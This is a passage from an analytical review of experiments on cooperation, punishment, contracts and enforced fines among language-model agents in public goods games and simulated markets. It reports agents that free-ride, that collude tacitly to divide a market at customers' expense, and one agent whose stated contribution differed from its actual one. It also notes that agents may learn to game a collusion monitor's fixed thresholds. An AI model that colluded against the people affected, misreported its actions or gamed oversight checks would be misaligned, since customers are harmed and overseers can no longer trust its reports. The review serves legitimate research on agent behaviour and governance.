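The samples are also small. Five runs with seven agents and 15 rounds produce 525 choices of institution, but they are closer to five observations than to 525, because seven copies of one model that respond to the same history are likely to make the same choice. The researchers note that groups in the no-change pattern adopted or rejected the sanctioning institution unanimously. The 43 percent for o3-mini-low may therefore mean that some groups joined and others stayed out, rather than that individual agents were undecided.

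In the experiment, o1-mini tended to leave the sanctioning institution and free-ride, but this is much weaker evidence for the general claim about reasoning models.

### The reasons agents gave

Every agent had to justify its decisions, and the researchers used GPT-4o to sort each justification into one or more of 15 categories, such as cooperative arguments and risk aversion. The table compares the increasingly cooperative models' reasons for choosing an institution with o1-mini's.

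| Reason given | Cooperative models (%) | o1-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Economic reasons of any kind | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Encouraging cooperation | 83.1 | 28.7 |
| Gaining control over the game or other agents | 68.5 | 30.1 |
| Avoiding risk | 5.8 | 36.7 |
| Avoiding complexity | 0.4 | 27.3 |
| Free-riding on others | 2.9 | 20.4 |
| Avoiding punishment or retaliation | 6.1 | 7.4 |

The agents that joined and those that left gave economic reasons equally often, so an interest in payoffs does not distinguish them. The cooperative models often expected to earn more by making the group cooperate. The o1-mini agents cited risk and complexity much more often than the cooperative models did, and cited explicit free-riding less often than either risk or complexity. They used free-riding and game-theoretic arguments more when explaining their contributions than when explaining whether they joined. A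 simpler institution with more predictable penalties might have attracted more of them.

Surprisingly few o1-mini agents mentioned punishment, given what happened to the agent that lost heavily in its first round. Some may have been worried about punishment but called it risk.

A model's stated reasons also may not show why it acted. One o1-preview agent said it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10. The researchers had already sorted the models by behaviour before comparing their justifications, so it is unsurprising that the justifications match what the agents did.

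### Rewards in place of punishments

People in the benchmark used 1.66 punishments for every reward. Every model punished less often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether such models understand deterrence at all. But no agent in the traditional groups contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so these agents had little free-riding to punish. We therefore cannot tell from the ratio how they would have treated a persistent free-rider.

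Rewards can also sustain cooperation in this game if agents give them only to contributors. Suppose each agent gives 3 tokens to every other member that contributes fully and nothing to one that free-rides. A contributor then receives 18 tokens from the other six, more than the 15.4 it could gain by free-riding. If everyone contributes, each agent gives 18 tokens and receives 18, so the group loses no tokens, whereas punishment destroys them.

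Rewards must continue for as long as cooperation does, while a credible threat of punishment need not be carried out once everybody contributes. An agent can also accept rewards without giving any, which is again second-order free-riding. Rewards given regardless of conduct have no effect on incentives. One Llama agent decided to reward all members equally because all had contributed fully, which is consistent with either a conditional reward or simple generosity.

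### Changes to the game and the prompt

The researchers tested whether their results depended on the exact rules by running Llama and o1-mini once under each of several variations. These were multipliers of 1.2 and 2.5, a punishment that took away only 1 token, a punishment that cost 3 tokens to impose, and endowments of 10 and 40 tokens. Llama chose the sanctioning institution at least 99 percent of the time under every variation. o1-mini's participation ranged from 12 percent with the multiplier of 2.5 to about 50 percent with the endowment of 10 tokens.

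With the higher multiplier, each contributed token was worth more to everybody, including its giver, yet the average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4. That is odd if o1-mini was simply calculating its own interest, but it may be chance, since there was only one run.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also rewrote the game as a community project, with an "Accountable Group" and an "Independent Group" as the two institutions. Llama's behaviour barely changed. Participation by o1-mini stayed at about 29 percent, but its free-riding fell from 69 percent to 46 percent. The researchers consider the main pattern intact, which is fair, though a drop that large suggests that wording has some effect. The new prompt mentioned the second 20 tokens only as something members of the Accountable Group receive, so an agent in the first round could reasonably have concluded that joining was worth 20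 tokens. Even so, o1-mini joined no more often overall.

The checks covered the most and least cooperative models but left out o3-mini, whose results were the worst fit for the claim about reasoning. Each group also used a single model, whereas groups would mix different models if owners chose their own agents.

### Contracts and mediators

An agent that joins the sanctioning institution cannot know how its peers will punish it, but a contract can state the penalty beforehand. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) lets agents propose such contracts, vote on them and decide whether to sign. Guzman Piedrahita also co-authored this study.

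The researchers used four games in which self-interest works against the group: the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does; a three-player public goods game; the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers can undercut each other's price; and the trust game, where an investor relies on a partner to share the returns. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own points. For most tests, they ran every possible line-up of models three times, and the whole study produced more than 50,000 decisions.

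A contract attaches a payment to each action. Each agent proposes a contract, then votes for every proposal it approves of. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Each agent then decides whether to sign it, and the contract takes effect only if everyone signs.

In the three-player game, each player has one point to keep or contribute, and the multiplier is 1.5. Keeping the point gains a player half a point, whatever the others do. Suppose a contract makes anyone who keeps the point transfer 1 point to the other two. Contributing then becomes the better choice for every player. If all sign and contribute, nobody is penalized, and each ends with 1.5 points instead of the 1 they would have if everyone kept their point.

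Such a contract works as a fine that the players accept in advance. Requiring everyone to sign also deals with the outsider problem from the seven-player calculation, because no player can refuse the contract and still benefit from the others signing it.

A mediator is a program that acts for the players who delegate their decision to it. Agents propose and vote on its plan, which sets what it will do for each possible number of delegating players. In the three-player game, a good plan is to contribute if all three delegate and to keep the points otherwise. If the mediator also contributed when only two players delegated, the third could stay out and earn 2 points while the other two earned 1 each.

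Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with repeated play against the same partners and reputation, where partners change but an agent can see their past actions. In one version of reputation, the agent can also see how those partners' earlier partners behaved. In the table, 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates. The public goods column shows the reported payoffs converted to the same scale.

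| Arrangement | All four games | Public goods game | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23 | 10 | not computed |
| Reputation, partners only | 32 | 17 | not computed |
| Repetition | 59 | 33 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 47 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 88 | 100 |

Contracts did best, especially in the public goods game. In theory, most of these arrangements can support full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. With reputation, agents cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Contracts were easier to use once signed, since each agent then only had to choose the action with the higher payoff. But contracts aren't guaranteed to work in theory either, because it is also an equilibrium for every agent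 to refuse to sign and then defect.

The agents were mostly willing to sign contracts. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 percent of the time, and all players then accepted the winning contract at even higher rates. In the public goods game, 94 percent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for each player, whatever the others did. Mediators did worse in that game, partly because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often proposed plans that did not work. GPT-4o and Qwen also did not consistently delegate to mediators that had won the vote.

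The last column of the table is relevant to the worry that deployers will switch to less generous agents. The researchers began with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those that earned more, using the payoffs already recorded. With no arrangement, this process removed the more cooperative models. Under contracts, mediators and repetition, it removed the models that handled the arrangement badly, and cooperation became almost universal. The calculation assumes that deployers choose models by these payoffs alone and that the models do not change.

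Signing a contract did not always benefit the signer. On the same scale, Gemini averaged 114 without reasoning and 106 with it under contracts. Both scores were higher than full cooperation would have given it, because the contracts transferred points to it from other players. Claude averaged 56 and GPT-4o 45. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had cooperated, though this average varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts. An owner might therefore want to limit what its agent can agree to pay.

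### Reasoning and instructions in the newer models

The researchers ran Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, which gives a cleaner test of reasoning's effect than the earlier experiment could. Both versions almost always defected when there was no arrangement, and both did well with contracts and mediators. Qwen, which is not a reasoning model, also defected without an arrangement. Reasoning does not appear to explain why some models cooperate and others don't here.

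The instructions may matter more. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave GPT-4o no goal, it always contributed more than 5 of its 20 tokens. In *CoopEval*, where the prompt told it to maximise its own points, GPT-4o free-rode in about 80 percent of public goods games without an arrangement. The experiments also used different releases of GPT-4o, and the first had 15 rounds and sanctions while the second had a single round. But a deployer can easily tell an agent to put its owner's earnings first, and a group cannot rely on cooperation that disappears under that instruction.

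That makes the results for contracts more encouraging than Llama's high participation. Agents accepted a possible penalty because signing served their assigned goal, and most justified their decisions at least partly by their own payoff. Both experiments used models from before 2026, so they do not show how newer models would choose.

### Who enforces the contract

In *CoopEval*, the software that runs the game enforces the contracts. It has a record of every player's actions and transfers points without error and without using any up. In the deterrence condition, the probability of being penalized for a violation is therefore 1. Players also don't need to have enough points to cover a transfer. One sample contract in the prompts awards 18 points for a single action, although in three of the four games no player can earn more than 6 without a contract. The mediator likewise always follows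 its published plan.

Real deployers would need someone they trust to find out who had contributed and to collect from any signatory that refused to pay. *CoopEval* shows that agents can often agree on penalties when these problems are solved, but it does not test whether they would sign if enforcement were expensive or unreliable.

Effective enforcement can also uphold harmful agreements. In the traveller's dilemma, cooperation means two sellers keep their prices high, which benefits them but harms their customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion. An enforcer that upholds every contract its members sign would uphold an agreement to fix prices just as it would uphold one to investigate fraudulent sellers.

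For theoretical reasons, *CoopEval* left out discussion without binding commitments, even though talk alone had worked well for people in the experiments by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner. Letting agents discuss a contract that nobody enforces would show how much of the cooperation in *CoopEval* depends on perfect enforcement.

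## Whether AI agents punish one another, and whether it helps

When no software enforces an agreement, the members of a group may have to punish one another. This often works in human experiments. Researchers have mostly found that language model agents will pay to punish one another, but that contributions stay the same or fall.

### The human benchmark

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put students in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed to a shared pool paid 0.4 tokens to each member. The groups played ten rounds in which members could pay to reduce one another's earnings and ten in which they could not. Contributions declined towards zero without punishment but rose when it was allowed, coming close to full cooperation in groups that kept the same members. People punished free-riders even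 when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, so that a punisher would rarely benefit if a free-rider later contributed more.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game played by 16 groups of participants around the world. Antisocial punishment is the punishment of people who contribute. In some places, participants punished high contributors about as much as low ones, and punishment there could fail to raise contributions. One motive is revenge, since a free-rider who has lost tokens may punish the cooperators in return. Rivalry could be another, because a player who spends 1 token to take 3 from another player gains on that player, much as a firm might gain on a competitor by filing a false report against it.

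In this game, a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12, because contributing them would have returned only 8. If each punishment token removes 3, the other three members need to use five in total to leave a free-rider worse off than contributing would. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that the average human contribution in the final round is 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

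### Punishment in the SILICA benchmark

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested whether social scientists can use language models as stand-ins for people. The benchmark, SILICA, consists of five games with published human results for comparison. Bin Tareaf ran it on twelve downloadable, open-weight models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

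The public goods game has the same payoffs as the human one. Four agents play ten rounds, and in the version with punishment, each can spend up to 10 points punishing each of the others, who lose 3 points for every point spent. Of the nine models for which Bin Tareaf could compare the versions with and without punishment, four contributed less in the final round when punishment was available. The largest drop was 10.6 points, or 53 percent of the 20-point endowment. The article does not report a significant rise for any of the other five.

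According to the game records, the typical model punished in 97 percent of runs and spent about 2.5 points per agent per round doing so. At that rate, each agent spends 2.5 points punishing others and loses another 7.5 when others punish it, for a total of 10. Full cooperation earns each agent only 12 points more than no cooperation, so this much punishment would use up most of the gain even if it produced full cooperation.

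Bin Tareaf also found that the more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models (−1 would be a perfect match). Two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, never punished, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf infers that the models respond to punishment in the opposite way to people.

This is suggestive, but the correlation covers only eleven models and has other possible explanations. Mentioning punishment might lead some models to treat the game as hostile, and so to both punish more and contribute less, without either causing the other. The two models that never punished also contributed the same share in every run without punishment, so they may just be unresponsive. The main results also show how much agents spent on punishment but not whom they punished. If they were punishing contributors, contributing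 less would be a sensible response.

Punishment also had little room to raise the models' contributions. Without it, people's contributions fall to about 15 percent of the endowment by the last round, but eight of the eleven models with complete results still contributed at least 78 percent, and two of them contributed everything. Even a well-aimed threat of punishment could not have raised those contributions by close to the 12-token increase seen in people.

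### Whom the agents punish

Teo's experiment had more room for an increase. It closely copied the human game, using six sizes of the open-weight Qwen 2.5 model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The paper's title refers to level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about one another. Teo argues that a language model reasons at one fixed level for each type of game, whereas people revise their expectations as they play.

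The last column below shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means agents punished high contributors more, which is the antisocial pattern.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Change | Punishment per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
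| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

Contributions fell slightly at every size. Teo gives no margins of error for these changes, so the smallest may be noise, but none of them resembles the rise seen in humans.

Three of the six models punished contributors more than free-riders, but this does not explain well why punishment failed. The largest fall came at 3 billion parameters, where punishment had almost no relation to what an agent had contributed. The 32-billion model punished low contributors more, yet contributions did not rise. If the last column of the table counts punishment points, each of which removes 3 tokens, then contributing one more token saved an agent about 0.75 tokens in penalties. Contributing that token costs 0.6 tokens,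 so on average the punishment was just large enough to make contributing worthwhile.

Revenge does not explain the antisocial pattern either. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was close to zero at every model size, between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo adds that the pattern was present in the first round, before any agent had been punished, which is true of the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models. The 7-billion model, however, punished low contributors in the first round and high contributors over the whole game.

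The prompts may account for some of this. Teo states that the paper's appendix reproduces every prompt the agents received. The prompts that ask for a contribution describe the pool but do not mention punishment, and the sample history lists contributions and earnings but no penalties. The prompt for the punishment stage shows only the current round. If the agents saw only these prompts, they did not know they could be punished when they first decided what to contribute. Later they could have noticed punishment only as an unexplained drop in earnings, and they had no record of it that might prompt them to retaliate. People in the human experiments know the rules before they start, so the agents would need to know them too for a fair comparison.

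Teo also reports that the program reading the agents' free-text answers to the punishment question recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number, so the true amount of punishment may be higher. Even random zeros would push the figures on targeting and retaliation towards zero, and errors that were more common in certain situations could distort them further, although Teo thinks the errors hardly affect these figures because they are relative measures. Teo presents the targeting result as one for others to replicate, because it changes direction between sizes and shifts with the wording of the prompt.

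The word used for the penalty also changed contributions. The figures in the table come from a prompt that called it a "deduction". Teo also tried "fee", "points" and "punishment" on four of the models, with the same costs each time. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and word, final contributions were lower than without a punishment stage. The exception was the 7-billion-parameter model with "fee", where they were about half a token higher. With the 14-billion-parameter model, contributions ended at 10.7 tokens under "punishment" and 5.9 under "points".

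No label was consistently better or worse, so harsh words were not reliably worse than mild ones in this experiment. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, rather than the associations of the word, lowers cooperation. But every version had the same cost, so comparing them cannot show what the cost did.

### Willingness to punish and reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether larger commercial models will pay to punish someone who has clearly broken a norm. It compared models with and without reasoning from four companies, and ran each scenario 100 times.

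In the second-party scenario, the agent has given 50 points to a partner, who received double that and gave nothing back. The agent can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. In the third-party scenario, the agent sees one participant take points from another. The taker gains 30 and the victim loses 50, and the agent can give up 6 points to take 30 from the taker. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model punished.

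| Model | Reasoning | Second-party | Third-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | yes | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 79 | 100 |

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less in both scenarios. DeepSeek's reasoning model punished less on its own behalf and slightly more on behalf of a third party, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed in the same directions when it used extended thinking. So reasoning does not generally reduce willingness to punish, although the paper's abstract suggests it does.

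Reasoning had a more consistent effect on cooperation. In all four model families, the reasoning version gave less in every cooperation game. Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within one model. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of single-round public goods games when it answered directly, and in 33 percent when it had to write out 15 steps first. This is better evidence that reasoning itself matters than a comparison of different models. However, the company behind the model often mattered more. Claude with extended thinking still contributed 93 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, contributed 23 percent.

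GPT-4o had the oddest results in the table, almost always punishing on behalf of a stranger but rarely on its own behalf. The person who wronged the stranger took points, while the person who wronged GPT-4o only failed to give them, and GPT-4o may treat taking as worse. If so, that would be a problem for enforcement in a public goods game, where free-riding is a failure to give.

The penalties in these scenarios would not deter a calculating offender. A partner who fails to give keeps 50 points and can lose only 30. The taker gains 30, so even certain punishment would only cancel the gain, and at o1's punishment rate of 59 percent the taker would still gain about 12 points on average. But the agent decides whether to punish only once, after the harm, when a selfish agent would not give up points to do so. The high rates are therefore evidence of some disposition to enforce norms.

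Each prompt named one offender and offered nobody else as a target, so these results are not evidence that the agents judge well whom to punish. The agent also had no gentler option. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents both reward and punish, every model rewarded more often than it punished.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play repeated public goods games with no way to punish. In groups with two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents initially contributed 95 percent of the time, but the group's cooperation eventually settled below 50 percent. Without a way to target free-riders, an agent can respond to them only by withholding its own contribution.

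### Sanctions over a shared resource

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a simulated fishery in which agents must learn the effects of their actions from experience, without a table of payoffs. Each round, the agents decide how hard to fish and may then punish another agent at some loss to themselves. They also see how more successful peers behaved, propose a community rule in plain language, and vote on the proposals. The simulation ends if the fish run out or any agent starves.

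The researchers first tested the design with simple programs that follow fixed rules. When they switched punishment off after round 15, cooperation collapsed and the fish stock shrank faster. Heavier penalties generally helped these programs survive longer, at least when the fish reproduced at a moderate rate.

The main experiments include no such test for the language model agents. Gupta and colleagues instead removed the information about successful peers, the vote, or both, and left the rest of the simulation the same. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 overall. Groups that could vote but not learn from peers lasted 38.2 of a possible 50 rounds when their agents started with selfish instructions. Agents in the groups that collapsed soonest could still punish, so the option to punish was evidently not enough by itself. How much it contributed in the other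 groups is unknown.

Voting's success here fits the human experiments, in which people did best with fines after they had talked and voted for them. Voting may help because everyone then knows what counts as a violation. The language model agents in this fishery decide for themselves whether somebody has broken the rule, so without an agreed rule two agents could punish opposite kinds of behaviour.

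*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compares the same shared resource with and without sanctions, using 41 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. Ten agents in two groups of five share a pool of 100 tokens, and each can take up to 10. The experimenter triples what is left and divides it equally among them. Each token an agent takes reduces its share of the remainder by 0.3, so taking the full 10 leaves it 7 tokens better off than taking none. With sanctions, agents can spend 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group, so an over-user's four groupmates could wipe out its gain by spending one token each.

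The agents kept taking large amounts even when sanctions were available. The researchers scored play from 0, the best outcome for everyone, to 1, the selfish equilibrium. In a regression that adjusted for model size, prompting and other factors, play was about 0.05 closer to the selfish end when sanctions were available, a small difference away from cooperation. However, agents could not punish anyone in the other group, even though both groups used the same pool, so an agent might have seen little point in policing its own group while five outsiders took what they liked.

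Kumar and colleagues also found that models with a reasoning mode were no less cooperative on average across their six games, whereas Li and Shirado found them less cooperative in four commercial model families.

### Agents in their own right and stand-ins for people

Bin Tareaf and Teo ask whether a model behaves like a person, so a group of agents that contributes everything without punishment counts against the model. Someone who wants agents to maintain a shared list of fraudulent sellers would welcome that result. They would worry instead about the finding that contributions drop once the agents can punish, which suggests leaving out the option to punish.

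Li and Shirado, Gupta and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues are more concerned with how AI agents will behave, although they too borrow games and comparisons from research on people. Only Kumar and colleagues checked whether behaviour in the games predicts anything about practical work. They had teams of agents analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that took more from the common pool in the games despite sanctions wrote more complete and slightly more accurate reports, but of lower quality. It is hard to draw a clear lesson about punishment from these mixed results, and the researchers call the associations predictive rather than causal.

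### Why punishment does not raise contributions

Perhaps the agents do not understand the incentives. SILICA tests this directly with the ultimatum game, where one agent proposes how to split 100 points and the other can reject the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, so rejecting a low offer punishes the proposer. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder received 40 points for rejecting. The responder should then reject anything below 40 and accept anything above. Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model called R1-Distill, did this. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40. A model that gets such a simple choice wrong is unlikely to work out that three other agents may fine it more than it gains by withholding.

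Alternatively, the models may be imitating experiments described in their training data. Another result in SILICA suggests such imitation. In a repeated game where Bin Tareaf had made cooperation the better choice in every round, Qwen3-32B always cooperated for nine rounds and then defected 32 percent of the time in the tenth, as people do in the ordinary version of the game. But imitation explains the punishment results poorly. The best-known finding from punishment experiments with people is that punishment raises contributions, and a model that copied this finding would have contributed more.

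The problem might also be that the models were small, but the evidence on size is mixed. Teo's largest model was the only one that clearly targeted low contributors for punishment, and the commercial models in Li and Shirado's scenarios were often willing to punish an obvious offender. But Teo's largest model gained nothing from its better targeting, and Kumar and colleagues tested models as large as 70 billion parameters. None of these experiments tested leading commercial models in a public goods game with and without peer punishment, so the finding that punishment lowers contributions applies only to open-weight models for now.

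Prompt wording probably explains more than any of the researchers allow. In SILICA, presenting an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence, with no new information, raised the contributions of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 4.2 tokens, or 21 percent of the endowment. That is more than any change in Teo's main comparison. If layout can have this much effect, adding a whole stage about punishment could shift contributions for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

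The high starting contributions and the prompts seem enough to explain why researchers did not find the increase seen in humans. They do not explain the largest falls in SILICA, where misdirected punishment or misread incentives seem more likely. An experimenter could separate these explanations by taking the decision to punish away from the agents. If a program announced a penalty for low contributions and applied it by a fixed rule, it would always punish the right agents, and any remaining failure would come from how the agents respond.

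## Whether fines from a central authority change what AI agents do

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with two firms, each run by a language model agent, to test a program that fines agents by a fixed rule. The firms behaved very differently under enforcement, while a written prohibition had little effect on their behavior. It is less clear whether the fines caused the change or whether customers would have benefited from it.

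In this market, the fines have to break up cooperation between the agents, whereas in the public goods game they have to support it. Two firms that avoid competing with each other both earn more, at their customers' expense.

### How two firms divide a market

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues based their market on one from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024). Two firms sell two products, A and B, and each can make up to 100 units a round. One firm makes A for 40 dollars a unit and B for 50, while the other has the opposite costs. If the two firms together sell Q units of a product, then

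price = 100 − Q / 2

In the competitive benchmark, the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, each firm maximises its own profit given what the other produces. Each firm sells about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33 dollars, and each firm earns about 1,444 dollars a round.

The firms can earn more by dividing the market. If each sells only the product that costs it less to make, it earns the most by making 60 units, which sell for 70 dollars each. Its profit rises to 1,800 dollars, and customers get 13 fewer units of each product at a higher price.

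Each firm still has a reason to cheat, because adding 20 units of the other firm's product could earn it another 200 dollars that round and cost its rival 600. A selfish firm holds back only if it expects the rival to retaliate. Lin and colleagues found that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 quickly settled into specialising, although they could not talk to each other and nobody had told them to collude.

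### From detection to suspension

The enforcement program follows a public file that lists every status a firm can have and every permitted change of status. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues present this design as one application of a wider proposal to govern AI agents through published rules. The program records each of its steps in a log that nobody can alter.

Every round, the program checks the firms' output for four signs of collusion: firms making large changes in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying almost equal for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed thresholds and no language model. The researchers set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, accepting that the program would miss some collusion in the early rounds.

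When the program finds enough evidence, it first issues a warning, which puts the firm under review but takes no money. If the signs persist, it fines the firm 35 percent of the round's profit at the lowest level, 75 percent at the next and 100 percent at the highest, with a minimum fine of 200 dollars. If the firm still continues, the program can suspend it, which forces it to produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

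Firms can also regain good standing, and warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds in which the market looks healthier, and can use it to lower its fine by one level. It can hold at most three credits, which lose their value over ten rounds. The program gives no relief while one firm dominates a product by more than roughly 77 percent to 23.

In theory, these graduated sanctions easily meet the deterrence condition. Dividing the market gains a firm 356 dollars a round, and the lowest fine takes 630 dollars of its 1,800-dollar profit, so the fine is large enough if at least about 56 percent of violations are fined. But because the fine is a share of profit, a firm being fined keeps 65 percent of whatever it earns, and it still does best in that round by producing what it would have produced without the fine. Its only reason to change is to avoid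 later fines.

### Enforcement against a written prohibition

The researchers compared three conditions and instructed the firms to maximise long-run profit in all of them. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, each firm's instructions contained a written ban on collusion, market division and artificially low output, and a remark that its decisions might be monitored. In the third, the program enforced its rules and gave each firm a notice every round.

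The two firms in each market used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and either shared a model or used different ones. Each condition had 15 runs of each of the six possible combinations, or 90 runs in total.

The main outcome is a collusion tier from 0 to 4, based on concentration (how far one firm dominates a product) and specialisation (how far a firm favours one product). Any excess over the competitive benchmark puts a run in at least tier 1. A run reaches tier 4, "severe", if specialisation is more than 150 percent above the benchmark, if concentration is more than 80 percent above it, or if both exceed somewhat lower limits.

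| Outcome | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Mild, tier 1 (%) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 47.8 |
| Strong or severe, tiers 3 and 4 (%) | 71.1 | 68.9 | 24.4 |
| Severe, tier 4 (%) | 50.0 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Both firms' total profit per run ($) | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six combinations. That consistency is stronger evidence than the total of 90 runs, because runs with the same models and prompts are likely to resemble one another. The six combinations are not fully independent either, since they use only three models.

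The prohibition had a small average effect, but the differences between models were larger. With the prohibition, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. A designer would have had to test the text on the particular model before relying on it.

The program took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. It imposed only 12 suspensions and refused 244 others because the firms had not shown signs of coordination for enough rounds in a row. The threat of fines was not enough on its own. Many firms broke the rules first and changed later, so the institution worked more by correcting firms than by deterring them.

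### What happened to prices

The collusion tier measures how firms divide products between them without measuring prices, so a severe tier does not necessarily mean that customers pay more. Lin and colleagues report that their firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which is specialised enough to count as severe. But together the two firms would sell 85 units of each product, and the market's formula would put the price at 57.50 dollars, less than the 63.33 that competing firms would charge.

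The outcome measure can also miss collusion. If both firms quietly limited themselves to 27.5 units of each product, the price would be 72.50 dollars, higher than under complete market division, and each firm would earn about 1,512 dollars, more than by competing. But neither would specialise or dominate, so the run would fall in tier 0, which the researchers label "no evidence". The program's check for nearly equal quantities might still detect this kind of collusion.

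Profits are inconclusive evidence of whether fines changed the firms' behavior. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report profits in the ungoverned runs as 26.6 times above the competitive level, but this appears to compare a whole run with a single round. The two firms' combined $79,829 equals their competitive profit over 27.6 rounds, so in any longer run they would have earned more by competing. Profits fell under enforcement, but the fines themselves account for part of the drop.

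The firms specialised less under enforcement, but we would need the prices in each condition to show that customers were better off. The problem is more serious because the program fined firms for the same concentration and specialisation that the researchers used to judge its success, so a firm that learned only to look diversified would count as a success. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

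### Fines or information

Enforced firms also received much more information than the others. Each notice listed the kinds of conduct under review, the firm's own status and its rival's, and any fine rate in force. It also contained advice to "diversify across commodities" and the number of clean rounds the firm still needed. An agent that follows instructions would have stopped specialising whether or not it cared about losing money.

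The written prohibition banned specialisation too, so the firms in that condition had been told what to avoid. But the same text also instructed each firm to set the quantities that maximised its own profit, and the text never changed in response to what the firm did. Enforcement therefore differed from the prohibition in at least three ways: it included fines, regular feedback and practical advice.

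Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did not run a condition with notices but no fines, or one with fines but no notices. While choosing their settings, they varied how prominently the notices mentioned fines, when firms could earn credits and how long fine levels lasted, but they report no results from these tests. Their logs might help separate the effect of fines from that of notices. If most firms diversified after a warning but before losing any money, the information in the notices probably caused much of the change.

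An experiment on a different market comes closer to separating the two. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The table gives the results for a prompt that led to high prices, with seven runs per row.

| Intervention | Collusion index | Runs above the competitive price |
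|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning about a regulator | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Undisclosed penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

The warning was two sentences that mentioned an antitrust regulator and possible penalties, but no penalty ever followed. Under the undisclosed penalty, the agents received no warning, and the software reduced their profit by an amount that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. Under Garra's formula, a firm that held the monopoly price for a long time would lose about $16 a round to the penalty, more than the extra $11 it made by charging that price instead of competing.

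Garra searched the agents' written plans for words such as "fine" and "regulat" and found no clear sign that they had worked out what was happening. They seem to have learned from experience that high prices paid badly. This is evidence that an unexplained penalty can change behaviour, and that a warning alone can change it somewhat. With one model and seven runs each, the gap between 0.24 and 0.08 may be partly due to chance. Under a second prompt, which mentioned undercutting the competitor, prices were already slightly below the competitive level, so neither intervention had much to correct.

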